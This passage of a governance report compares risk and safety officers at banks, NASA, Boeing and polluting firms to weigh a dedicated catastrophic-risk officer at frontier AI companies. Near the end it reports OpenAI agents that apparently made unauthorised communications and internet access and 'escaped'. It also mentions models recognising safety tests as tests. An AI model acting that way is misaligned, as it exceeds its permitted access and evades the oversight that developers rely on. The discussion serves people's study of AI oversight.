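Only about 85 of the 372 banks in the sample, mostly larger ones, disclosed whom the CRO reported to, so the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Aebi and colleagues also could not rule out that other differences between banks explained the result. For example, a board that asks to hear from its risk officer may be more careful in general.

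The study covers only 18 months of crisis, when caution helped banks. According to the study, a CRO who had restrained a bank in 2005 might have lowered its profits relative to its rivals' and annoyed its shareholders. An officer at an AI company would be in that position most of the time, since no one is rewarded for caution when a catastrophe doesn't happen.

### Chief risk officers and new derivatives

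In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined the 157 largest banks in the United States from 1995 to 2010 and measured their holdings of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a CRO were "substantially more likely" to use credit derivatives, swaps and privately traded options, which are the riskiest kinds. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

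That contrast makes the finding more convincing. If banks with CROs had expanded all their trading, they should have held more of the older contracts too.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest two reasons. The first is that risk experts had come to see their job differently. They had gained influence in the 1980s by helping banks through a series of crises, then lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when bankers saw less need for them. To show they were still useful, they began to promise the highest possible return for a given amount of risk.

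Suppose a bank's rules allow it to risk losing $100 million, and its current positions could lose $70 million. A traditional risk manager would see the remaining $30 million as a safety margin, but a CRO who wants the best return for the permitted risk would see it as waste and might recommend derivatives to use it up. Pernell told Newswise that the new officers thought this margin for error "didn't serve shareholders".

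Experts in legal compliance tend to make the opposite mistake and exaggerate the danger of punishment, because that makes their own jobs more important, according to UC Irvine's abstract of Dobbin's talk. CROs instead offered to take the bank close to the legal limit without breaking the law. Regulators who wanted someone to restrain risk-taking may not have realised that some banks were appointing a business adviser. Mikes, in *Chief risk officers at crunch time*, warned of such an "expectations gap", and found that some risk departments wanted a say in major business decisions while others wanted risk to become part of how the bank measured performance.

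The second reason is moral licensing, the psychologists' term for people feeling freer to behave badly after doing something good. Pernell and colleagues describe a version they call organisational licensing, in which the managers of a bank's trading desks police themselves less after the bank appoints a CRO. A manager who used to turn down a doubtful trade might now let it through, assuming the CRO's staff will catch it if it's dangerous. The CRO's staff see only a summary of the desk's trades and assume the manager has looked at each one.

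The investor Warren Buffett had the same worry. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Governance Intelligence, he wrote that a chief executive "must not delegate risk control", and that any serious trouble at his company, Berkshire Hathaway, would be his own fault, not a risk officer's or a committee's.

Both reasons predict that banks with CROs will hold more new derivatives, so the holdings alone don't show which mattered more. The remedies also differ. A company can address the first by telling the officer to reduce harm instead of seeking the best return for the risk, and by basing their pay on that. Licensing could happen even under an ideal officer, because it is a change in how everyone else behaves. To prevent it, the company has to keep the managers who create a risk responsible for it and check that they act accordingly.

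The study has two important weaknesses. First, banks can use derivatives to reduce risk, such as a swap that protects against a change in interest rates, so holding them doesn't necessarily mean losing money. Second, the banks chose when to appoint their CROs, and some may have done so because of their derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses tended to have stronger risk controls, perhaps because they needed them.

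By contrast, Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 version found that banks whose risk functions scored as powerful on their index in 2006 traded fewer derivatives in the crisis years. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the officer's power. Pernell and colleagues mostly looked at whether a bank had a CRO, and a bank that gives someone the title but no authority might get the licensing without the restraint. Canada is another reason for caution. Many banks there also appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives, and Pernell didn't yet know why.

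### What happened when regulators required a CRO

A legal requirement to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) is a better test of whether the role reduces risk than voluntary appointments are, because whether a bank has a CRO no longer depends on the bank's character. Researchers can see whether risk changes at banks that would never have appointed one by choice.

The rules under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created such a test by requiring a risk committee at banks with $10 billion or more in assets and a CRO at those with $50 billion or more. The Act itself required only the committee. The Federal Reserve added the CRO in the detailed rules, which it proposed in 2011 and completed in March 2014. The CRO had to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The committee had to meet at least quarterly, have an independent chair and include someone with risk management experience.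 In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues followed 94 listed banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that the new rules forced to change with banks of a similar size that already complied. Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. If risk fell equally in both groups, the cause was probably something that affected all the banks, such as the end of the crisis, rather than the new officers and committees.

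| Requirement | Banks that already complied | Banks that had to change | Risk at the second group, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee | 38 | 14 | No significant change |
| CRO | 19 | 4 | Rose by an amount equal to 23% of the typical level |

The 23% figure is probably misleading. It depends on only four banks and is not statistically significant when the crisis years of 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Balasubramanyan and colleagues noticed that risk rose more during the crisis at banks that already had a CRO or a risk committee. Risk at those banks then had further to fall when markets calmed, so the four banks would have seemed to get riskier by comparison even if their new officers had no effect.

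The researchers also compared banks just below the $10 billion threshold with banks just above it, which should be similar in most ways except for the new rule. The risk committee again made no significant difference. The researchers couldn't repeat the test for CROs because only three banks near the $50 billion threshold were suitable. The CRO requirement also didn't significantly change banks' estimated chance of default or their trading in derivatives. The study therefore doesn't confirm Pernell and colleagues' result, though data from four banks could hardly have refuted it.

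Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer two explanations. Closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more, so that the changes cancelled out. Or banks may have filled the posts without giving the officers real power. The average bank used the word "risk" 170 times in its annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but the researchers concede that this increase could be "window dressing".

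Dodd-Frank also introduced stress tests and restrictions on trading, and the study's comparison works only if these affected both groups of banks equally. The study also covers only banks that were reluctant to appoint a CRO, so it can't measure the effect of the post at most of the largest banks, which had already chosen to have one by 2010.

### Risk committees that banks chose for themselves

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) studies board risk committees rather than CROs at listed American banks from 2003 to 2018. It compares banks that were willing to have a committee with banks that were reluctant. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in the sample with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. Those 24 were no safer in the crisis than the other 37. Their share prices were as volatile and they lost as much on loans, while their return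 on assets was lower.

Over the whole period, banks that set up a committee in 2010 or later, when the law was about to require one, were no less risky afterwards. Banks that did so earlier had lower tail risk, but their share prices moved more from day to day, so it isn't clear that they became safer overall.

The expertise of the committee's members seems to have mattered more. Among banks that set up a committee voluntarily, moving from no members with relevant expertise to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's total assets. That is a large effect, since bad loans at banks with committees averaged only 0.5% of total assets in 2006. These banks also earned more for each unit of risk they took. But the measure of expertise is crude, because a master's degree in business was enough to qualify. Banks that choose to recruit experts probably also care about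 risk in other ways.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees in 2017, 14 of them at banks. The chairs described active committees that dealt mainly with the CRO and got information without going through the chief executive. They reported spending an average of 54% of meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections. On a scale from one (never) to five, they rated how often the committee disagreed with managers about risk policy at an average of 1.7. Managers may have been proposing sensible policies, or the committees may have been easy to satisfy. People who agree to be interviewed about their own work are unlikely to say that they approve whatever managers propose.

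A committee can also do some harm. One drawback Stulz and colleagues list is that directors who aren't on it may lose interest in risk. This is much like the licensing that Pernell and colleagues describe on the trading floor. An AI company that sets up a safety committee should therefore make sure the full board still discusses the largest risks.

### Silicon Valley Bank and JPMorgan

Two well-known failures show how a bank can comply, or nearly comply, with the rules without being safe. Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank with $212 billion in assets, had no CRO for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive. During the vacancy, which lasted about eight months, interest rates rose quickly and reduced the value of the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first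 sign of trouble. They did so in March 2023, and the bank collapsed.

The bank bought most of those bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it did have a CRO, and it had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk at times since 2017, so its problems began before the vacancy. A determined CRO might still have persuaded it to sell some bonds early in 2022, when the losses were smaller. The vacancy also suggests that the bank's leaders cared little about the post. They left it empty in the year they most needed a CRO, even though the bank was far above the size at which the Federal Reserve required one.

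JPMorgan Chase had both a CRO and a board risk committee when it lost about $6 billion in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out. The loss came from a trading strategy run from London by the bank's chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare cash.

Early in 2012 that office appointed its first formal chief risk officer, who had little experience of managing risk, and the bank as a whole got a new one in January. That month the office adopted a new model that roughly halved its estimate of possible losses. Its trading broke the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, and managers mostly responded by raising the limits or disputing the figures. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, later told the Senate that people in key control roles had been in transition and that the risk staff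 had generally failed to challenge the traders.

A newcomer with an unfamiliar model and little experience would find it hard to tell a confident trader to stop. OpenAI's heads of preparedness, who stayed seven or eight months on average, could easily have the same difficulty. But these are individual cases, and banks with experienced risk officers have also lost billions.

### What carries over to catastrophic technological risk

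The studies of banks depend on frequent losses. Even "tail risk" covers the worst 12 or 13 trading days of every year, which are far more frequent than a catastrophe that happens once or never. Suppose an officer halves a company's annual chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had 980 bank-years of data, where a bank-year is one bank observed for one year. Over as many company-years, we would expect about 1 catastrophe without officers and 0.5 with them. That difference would be too small to detect, and there are only about a dozen frontier AI companies, so studies of this kind will never show directly whether a dedicated officer prevents extinction.

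Banks also have generally accepted measures of risk. Their risk models often fail, as JPMorgan's did, but when a loan goes bad, the CRO can show the board the loss in dollars. An officer at an AI company has to rely on tests that the AI model may recognise as tests. If two experts disagree about whether a model could help to cause a pandemic, there may be no figure that can settle the disagreement.

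A bank CRO works alongside supervisors who inspect the bank and read its risk committee's minutes. If the chief executive ignores the CRO's warning, the supervisor may repeat it. AI companies have fewer inspectors with much weaker powers, so a dedicated officer would get less outside help and would depend more on formal authority inside the company than a bank CRO does. The advantage is that the officer might not spend half of every meeting on regulatory business.

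A bank's CRO also has a different goal from an officer dedicated to existential or long-term technological risk. A bank makes money by taking risks, and Stulz and colleagues argue that a good risk committee may lead it to take more, because directors who trust their figures can be bolder. A finding that bank risk didn't fall therefore doesn't prove that the CRO failed. The dedicated officer is meant to protect people outside the company, who gain little from a bolder board, and has achieved nothing if the danger to them stays the same after the appointment. The studies also mostly measure losses to shareholders, who would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

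The human problems carry over to AI companies much better than the numbers do. Licensing may even be worse there. A careless trader will often lose money within months and learn from it, but a researcher who stops looking for dangerous behaviour because the officer's team now does so may see no consequences for years. The company could watch for this by recording who first reports each safety problem. If researchers first reported 30 problems in the year before the appointment and only ten in the year after, while models grew more capable, the researchers have probably become less careful.

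A dedicated officer could also treat a safety threshold as a target, much as some CROs treated their banks' safety margins. If stronger safeguards become compulsory for models that can do eight-hour hacking tasks, an officer who wants to be helpful might advise researchers on how to keep a model at seven and a half hours. The model would comply with the policy, but there would be little room for error in the tests.

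The advantage of reporting to the board rather than the chief executive probably carries over to AI companies too, because their chief executives also want growth. Aebi and colleagues' evidence for this advantage is modest because it comes from about 85 banks in one crisis. The Dodd-Frank results suggest that a law requiring AI companies to appoint an officer would achieve little if it gave the officer no power.

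Researchers could still learn something about officers at AI companies by studying near misses. Escapes from restricted environments, alerts that nobody answered in time and late safeguards are much more common than catastrophes. If companies recorded near misses in the same way, researchers could compare companies that have an officer with companies that don't. JPMorgan's 330 broken limits were near misses, and they came before most of the loss. A company with an officer might report more near misses at first because someone was looking for them.

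## Safety and sustainability officers in other industries

Recording near misses helps only if somebody acts on the records. For 22 years, foam insulation broke off the fuel tanks of NASA's space shuttles and struck the spacecraft, and the agency's managers came to treat the damage as a routine maintenance issue. In January 2003, a large piece broke off 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in Columbia's left wing. Hot gas entered the hole when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

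NASA has had a senior safety official at its headquarters since 1986. Boeing has had one since 2021, and many large companies have chief sustainability officers, who are supposed to reduce the harm their companies do to others. None of these officers works on existential risk, but crashes and pollution are easier to observe than existential risks, so there is more evidence on whether these posts are effective.

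### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

NASA created its headquarters safety office after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The commission that investigated the accident wanted the office's head to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head never got that authority. The office set policy and gave advice, while the safety staff who supported the shuttle programme still depended largely on it for funding, and the programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy" from them.

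In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, warned that NASA's safety organisation was not independent. It suggested that most of the agency's safety managers wanted central funding because of this lack of independence. NASA still had not introduced central funding by Columbia's final flight in 2003.

The headquarters office signed the certificate of flight readiness before each launch, so it formally shared in approving launches. But the manager who ran the safety review for headquarters was also the shuttle programme's safety manager, so he had to assess his own work independently.

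The safety staff also had too few engineers to do their own analysis, so the people they faced in meetings "almost always" had more information. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model that was suitable only for debris about 400 times smaller, and the safety staff didn't step in. The engineers also asked for pictures of the wing, but programme managers refused, so the engineers had to try to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence that could have shown it.

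The investigators thought that NASA had reversed the burden of proof and that managers should have had to show that Columbia was safe. An AI company would make the same mistake if it asked its risk officer to prove that a model was dangerous but wouldn't provide the computing power to test it.

Safety staff can hardly challenge a programme that controls their budget. But independent funding alone might not have saved Columbia, because a safety engineer who didn't understand the computer model would probably still have accepted its results.

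### An independent technical authority

The investigators looked for organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. One was the US Navy, which had operated nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its reactor programme separates the people who set technical requirements from the managers who must consider cost and schedule. The programme's director serves for at least eight years, whereas OpenAI's heads of preparedness each held the post for less than a year.

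Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The failure rate was 2.9% for launches it checked and 14.6% for commercial launches, though differences in rockets and budgets could explain some of that gap.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set technical standards, analyse hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

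Only this authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly when part of the shuttle doesn't meet a requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure would destroy the spacecraft and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. Under the new system, a shuttle manager would still be responsible for a safe flight but couldn't relax a standard to meet a launch date.

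NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority. The chief engineer passed parts of that authority to named experts, called warrant holders, who each covered a system, such as shuttle propulsion, or an engineering discipline. A central fund paid for their work. Warrant holders didn't report to programme managers and had the same authority as them on matters of human safety, so either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

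In 2005 the warrant holders reviewed the risks of the first shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia. According to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), some people complained privately about how long this took. Wayne Hale, who chaired the shuttle's mission management team, expected it to "help keep program management on track".

Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that year, soon began to replace the warrant holders. He moved their authority into existing engineering departments, whose staff knew the projects well but might be checking work they had helped to do. AI companies face the same choice when they decide how much safety work to keep inside research.

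NASA kept the budgets and careers of its Technical Authority engineers separate from the programmes. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the programme doesn't fund the engineer who holds the authority, and engineering management signs that engineer's appraisal. NASA reviewed the system in 2018 and kept the independent funding (*BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018).

### Dissent at NASA in 2006 and 2024

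In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam from small ramps on the fuel tank might still damage it. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, NASA had never before decided to launch after both the safety office and the chief engineer had found the risk unacceptable.

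Both men signed the flight certificate, but they crossed out the words of agreement and wrote down their reasons. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

The two votes were advisory because Griffin could overrule them, but they were still much better than the silence of 2003. O'Connor voted no partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin. Griffin then accepted the risk knowingly and on the record, though one safe landing doesn't show that he was right to do so.

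In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and NASA spent much of the summer deciding whether the two astronauts should return in it. The Space Review reported that Russ DeLoach, the head of NASA's safety office, told reporters he was focused on "combating organizational silence".

NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty. Another thruster failed on the way down, and if its one remaining backup had also failed, anyone on board would have died.

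The discussions that led to this cautious decision were less reassuring. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes a NASA investigation, published in February 2026, that drew on 66 interviews. Some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Investigators had criticised NASA for the same thing in 2003. One interviewee compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". NASA admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

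Technical authority had by then existed for almost 20 years, but not every engineer felt free to object. NASA says its outside safety panel continues to list technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports that the panel thinks it needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and sustained support from leaders.

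SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. A safety office's separate budget is of limited use if the engineers it needs have left.

### Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer

Boeing's board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing appointed Michael Delaney as its first chief aerospace safety officer, according to AVweb's *Boeing Names First Chief Aerospace Safety Officer*. His office brought the company's safety programmes together. According to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2023*, the company had documented and started to use more than 600 additional design practices.

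On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets. They did not record this, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts were back in place.

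Delaney had been in the post for three years. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight in the factory. It also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, for not making Boeing fix a recurring problem with its records of removed parts.

| What went wrong | Could the safety officer have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Workers didn't record that they had opened the plug | Not on the day, but the officer could have pressed for better training |
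| Boeing had often failed to record removed parts | Yes, by treating each case as a near miss and taking the pattern to the board |
| Boeing's safety management system didn't catch the problem | Yes, because the officer was leading work on that system |
| A supplier delivered a fuselage with faulty rivets | Only indirectly, through Boeing's standards for suppliers |
| The FAA's inspections were ineffective | No |

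A safety management system is a company's routine for finding hazards and dealing with them before they cause an accident. The NTSB judged that Boeing's system was inadequate during the two years before the blowout. A safety officer can't check every bolt but should notice when the same mistake keeps happening, so this is the strongest criticism of the post. But Delaney had to introduce the system across a very large company, and three years may have been too short for it to reach every part of the factory.

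Seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes published its review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel had started work in 2023 and did not investigate the door plug. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Boeing had adopted the right written policies, but many employees didn't understand their part in them, and the procedures were complicated and kept changing.

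The panel also looked at the Boeing engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. A reorganisation had made it harder for managers to punish them for unwelcome decisions, but managers could still do so through pay and layoff rankings.

The new title therefore seems to have changed Boeing's documents and structure sooner than it changed daily work. An AI company could have the same problem if its officer published an excellent testing policy that some of its engineers never read.

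Boeing has since made the post more important. Broderick reported in *Boeing Names Ruhmann As New Chief Safety Officer* that Don Ruhmann replaced the retiring Delaney in March 2025. The officer sits on the company's Executive Council and is accountable to the board's safety committee, according to Boeing's *Don Ruhmann*.

In an interview with Aerospace America in January 2026, Ruhmann described a team of just over 1,200 people. About 150 pilots work with airlines around the world and report what they learn. When Boeing wanted to build more 737s each month, the team helped model whether faster production would let more defects through.

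That is far more staff than any AI company is known to have given a comparable officer. But Ruhmann's engineers also lead the safety assessments that Boeing needs to certify its aircraft, so the office does some of the work an independent officer would check. Ruhmann previously ran aircraft development, which gives him expertise but means he could easily end up reviewing his own past decisions.

It is too early to tell how much the post has improved safety. Ruhmann says that progress is hard to measure "until you get out and actually feel it and see it". If accidents become rarer, other changes could also be the reason. Ruhmann credits the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with leading the change in culture. The FAA limited 737 production after the accident and made a safety management system compulsory for manufacturers of commercial aircraft. Boeing lists leadership changes, stronger supplier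 oversight and better training among its reforms.

### Do chief sustainability officers reduce harm?

Boeing's safety officer protects passengers, whose deaths would also badly damage Boeing. A chief sustainability officer (CSO) often deals with harm that costs the company much less, such as pollution that makes a factory's neighbours ill. In that respect, a CSO is more like a dedicated officer for existential risk. There are also enough CSOs for statistical studies. The number of S&P 500 companies with a CSO rose from 25 in 2004 to 90 in 2014, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Make the Most of a Chief Sustainability Officer*.

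The most direct evidence comes from *An Empirical Evaluation*, a study presented at Warwick Business School. It used data on the toxic chemicals that American factories released from 2000 to 2020 and found that appointing a CSO could reduce releases by 20%. Like the studies of banks, it compared changes at companies with and without the appointment. For example, if factories without a CSO cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 90, similar factories with one would cut theirs to 72.

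A 20% cut would be a large benefit from one appointment, but, as with banks and their risk officers, a company may appoint a CSO because it has already decided to cut its pollution. American factories also estimate and report their own releases, so a new officer might change the estimates as well as the pollution.

Ruchunyi Fu, Yi Tang and Guoli Chen compared S&P 500 companies with and without a chief sustainability officer (CSO) from 2005 to 2014 (*Strategic Management Journal*, 2020). Companies with a CSO scored better on ratings of social responsibility, and the officers seemed to do more to reduce irresponsible conduct than to increase good works. This is encouraging for a dedicated risk officer, whose job is mainly to prevent harm.

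However, ratings do not always reflect how a company behaves under financial pressure. American companies that only just meet their profit forecasts tend to release more toxic pollution that year, and the increase is larger at companies with high environmental ratings. This could be another case of moral licensing, or managers may think that a good reputation will protect them. Either way, an AI company with a respected safety officer might still cut corners on safety in a bad quarter.

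The effect of the post also seems to depend on outside pressure. In a 2019 study in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Patricia Kanashiro and Jorge Rivera found that whether chief sustainability officers made American companies greener depended on how heavily regulators pressed the industry. A company may listen to its officer more when ignoring the officer could lead to a fine.

The link with reporting is easier to explain than the link with conduct, because reports cost less than new factory equipment and an officer with a small budget can finish one within a year. In the same journal in 2014, Gary Peters and Andrea Romi linked sustainability officers and environmental committees of the board to fuller disclosure of greenhouse gas emissions. A company can disclose its emissions in full without reducing them. *The CSO at an Inflection Point*, an industry report by Sustainable Brands, describes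 sustainability work at many companies as still concentrated in reporting, compliance or isolated projects. A dedicated risk officer could likewise spend most of the year on the company's published risk report.

Some companies have given their CSOs more standing. *Compensation Incentives and the Effect of Chief Sustainability Officers* (Black, Ding and colleagues, 2024) notes that CSOs are increasingly among the five highest-paid executives. At banks, such high pay was one sign of a powerful risk officer. Other companies are losing interest. Weinreb Group (2026), a recruitment firm that has tracked CSOs at American public companies for 16 years, said in July that their number had fallen and that fewer reported to the chief executive. Support for an officer can fade when public attention moves on, even though a long-term risk may remain.

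### Budget, technical staff and access to the top

The spaceflight and aviation cases suggest that a safety officer particularly needs a budget that the people under scrutiny can't cut, engineers who can repeat an important analysis, and direct access to whoever can accept the risk, as O'Connor had in 2006. The engineers matter because objections without evidence are easy to dismiss.

NASA's experience with Starliner suggests that these conditions are not enough if leaders already want a particular answer. Without them, however, even a brave and capable officer will struggle. The studies of CSOs are less helpful because they mostly compare companies with and without the post, so they offer little evidence about which powers made a difference.

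Case evidence of this kind is weak. Accident investigators know the outcome and look for faults, which they usually find. NASA flew the shuttle safely 87 times between Challenger and Columbia with roughly the same safety organisation. A company with equally poor arrangements that avoids an accident by luck never gets a seven-month inquiry, so nobody can count how often such arrangements don't lead to an accident.

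Good results after a reform don't prove much either. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after the Columbia accident without losing an orbiter. It had lost two in the previous 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8%. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68%.

An AI company can check for the three conditions without waiting for an accident. Its board could ask how many of the officer's last ten requests for computing power the research department refused, whether the officer's staff have ever repeated a test and got a different result, and how many days the officer's last serious warning took to reach a director.

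## The arguments for and against a dedicated officer

An officer can have a budget, engineers and direct access to the board and still not be worth appointing, because the organisation may do nothing very dangerous or somebody else may be better placed to do the job. The case for the post depends on five premises:

1. Decisions inside the organisation affect the chance of a catastrophe.
2. The people already responsible for risk leave part of that danger unmanaged.
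3. One senior person would handle it better than several people who share the duty.
4. That person can get enough information and authority to change decisions.
5. The benefits exceed the costs, including the cost of making people feel safer than they are.

The argument depends on all five premises. A board that thought each one 80% likely, and independent of the others, should be only about 33% confident that all of them hold. But the board can influence some of them, such as how much authority the officer gets, even if it can't easily change how dangerous its technology is.

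### Who supports such a post

AI governance experts favoured a similar post in a 2023 survey. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people to say how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Fifty-one replied in April and May, including 25 from the companies themselves. One statement was that each company should have a chief risk officer (CRO), "a senior executive who is responsible for risk management". Of the 38 people who answered it, 19 strongly agreed, 11 somewhat agreed, three were neutral, one strongly disagreed and four didn't know.

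| Practice | Answers | Agreed | Didn't know | Mean score (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 51 | 98.0% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 10.8% | 1.39 |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 10.5% | 1.38 |
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86.3% | 0% | 1.29 |
| Enterprise risk management | 51 | 56.9% | 25.5% | 1.00 |

The mean score across all 50 statements was 1.39, so the experts' support for a CRO was about average for the list and is weak evidence for a dedicated officer. The statement covered risk management in general and didn't specify whom the officer would report to or whether they could stop anything. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask the experts for their reasons, and suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. They also chose the experts mainly for their work on AI safety and governance, and suggest that future surveys include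 experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend a senior executive, often called a chief risk officer (CRO), who is accountable for the risk management process but doesn't own risks or make decisions about them. They argue that the managers who make those decisions have deadlines and performance targets, so someone without those targets has to challenge them.

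In their hypothetical example, once a model scores 60% on a test of hacking ability, the company's security must reach a set level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the company can't reach that level, it must pause development. They would make a senior manager responsible for this risk, while the CRO's staff would track the test score and the security level, and challenge the manager's interpretation of them.

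This is hard to reconcile with requiring the officer to sign every major release, because signing is itself a decision about risk. A company can reduce the conflict by making the head of research propose each release and defend the evidence for it. The officer could then only accept or refuse the proposal, and the head of research could appeal a refusal to the board.

Campos and colleagues borrow their structure from other industries and don't test whether it reduces harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which found few executive risk officers, used their framework as its benchmark. SaferAI produced both, so together they count as one organisation's view.

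### Competition and the effect of one company's choices

Managers at a frontier AI company make dangerous decisions, but those decisions might not change what happens to the world. If a careful company slows down alone, a rival with weaker safeguards may release an equally dangerous model a few months later.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" (Amodei, 2026).

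Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, so the total risk is about 4.9%. If one halves its risk and the others don't react, the total falls to about 4.4%. The gain disappears if the other four each rise to about 1.12%, perhaps because they hurry to win the careful company's customers.

Even a small increase in the risks that rivals take can cancel out one company's restraint, and their response will depend on what the company does. Protecting a model against theft or limiting what the company's own AI agents can do gives rivals little reason to hurry, but a year-long pause might give them a strong one. The officer should therefore include rivals' likely reactions in any advice to delay.

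A company can also promise to slow down only if others do. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a contract whose rules for stopping work would take effect only once a set number of AI companies had signed, as with many treaties. Until then, each company would publish who can stop its projects and which checks it must finish before the next major step. Publishing this would not reveal how to build a better model, so a company would lose little by going first. The proposal is untested, and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still withdraw if stopping became expensive.

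### The work a chief risk officer could absorb

A company that already has a CRO may not need a second officer. The CRO has staff and access to the board, and two risk executives might argue over who handles what. In the limited-liability example, a CRO who looked only at the company's accounts would miss nearly all the expected harm, but the board could fix that by instructing the CRO to include harm to outsiders in risk reports.

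This objection holds where catastrophic risk would take up little of the CRO's time. It is weaker at frontier AI companies, where much of the work seems to be neglected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all 12 companies less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most scored near zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks. The companies mostly responded to the danger of people losing control of an AI system by describing research they might do rather than safeguards. A CRO with other duties would have to neglect some of this work.

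A company may also have no CRO whose job the board could widen. Schuett reviewed the leading developers' public information, and none seemed to have appointed one. A company without a CRO has to create a post anyway, and can design it around the risk that matters most.

### When risk is everybody's job

A company is badly run if only one person in it worries about catastrophe. Researchers choose the training data, engineers notice strange behaviour, and product managers decide which customers get access, so all of them need to take the danger seriously. Appointing an officer could make them less careful, as may have happened to traders at banks that appointed chief risk officers.

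But when everyone shares responsibility, bad news can fail to reach senior leaders. Campos and colleagues point out that managers at every level have an incentive to report good news, so senior leaders may receive only a small fraction of the information they need. If each of four levels of management passes on 70% of serious concerns, only 24% reach the top. An officer who talks directly to engineers can bypass most of those levels.

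OpenAI's escaped agents show why somebody needs to connect early warnings. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in May 2026, but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A dedicated officer might have connected these signs sooner. But OpenAI had a head of preparedness during those months, so employing somebody to work on catastrophic risk is evidently not enough. That person also has to receive the reports and have time to investigate them.

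A company can give everyone the power to object and still have an officer. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company could similarly let any engineer halt a suspicious training run. The officer would make sure the mechanism worked and engineers dared to use it, and would look for patterns in the stops.

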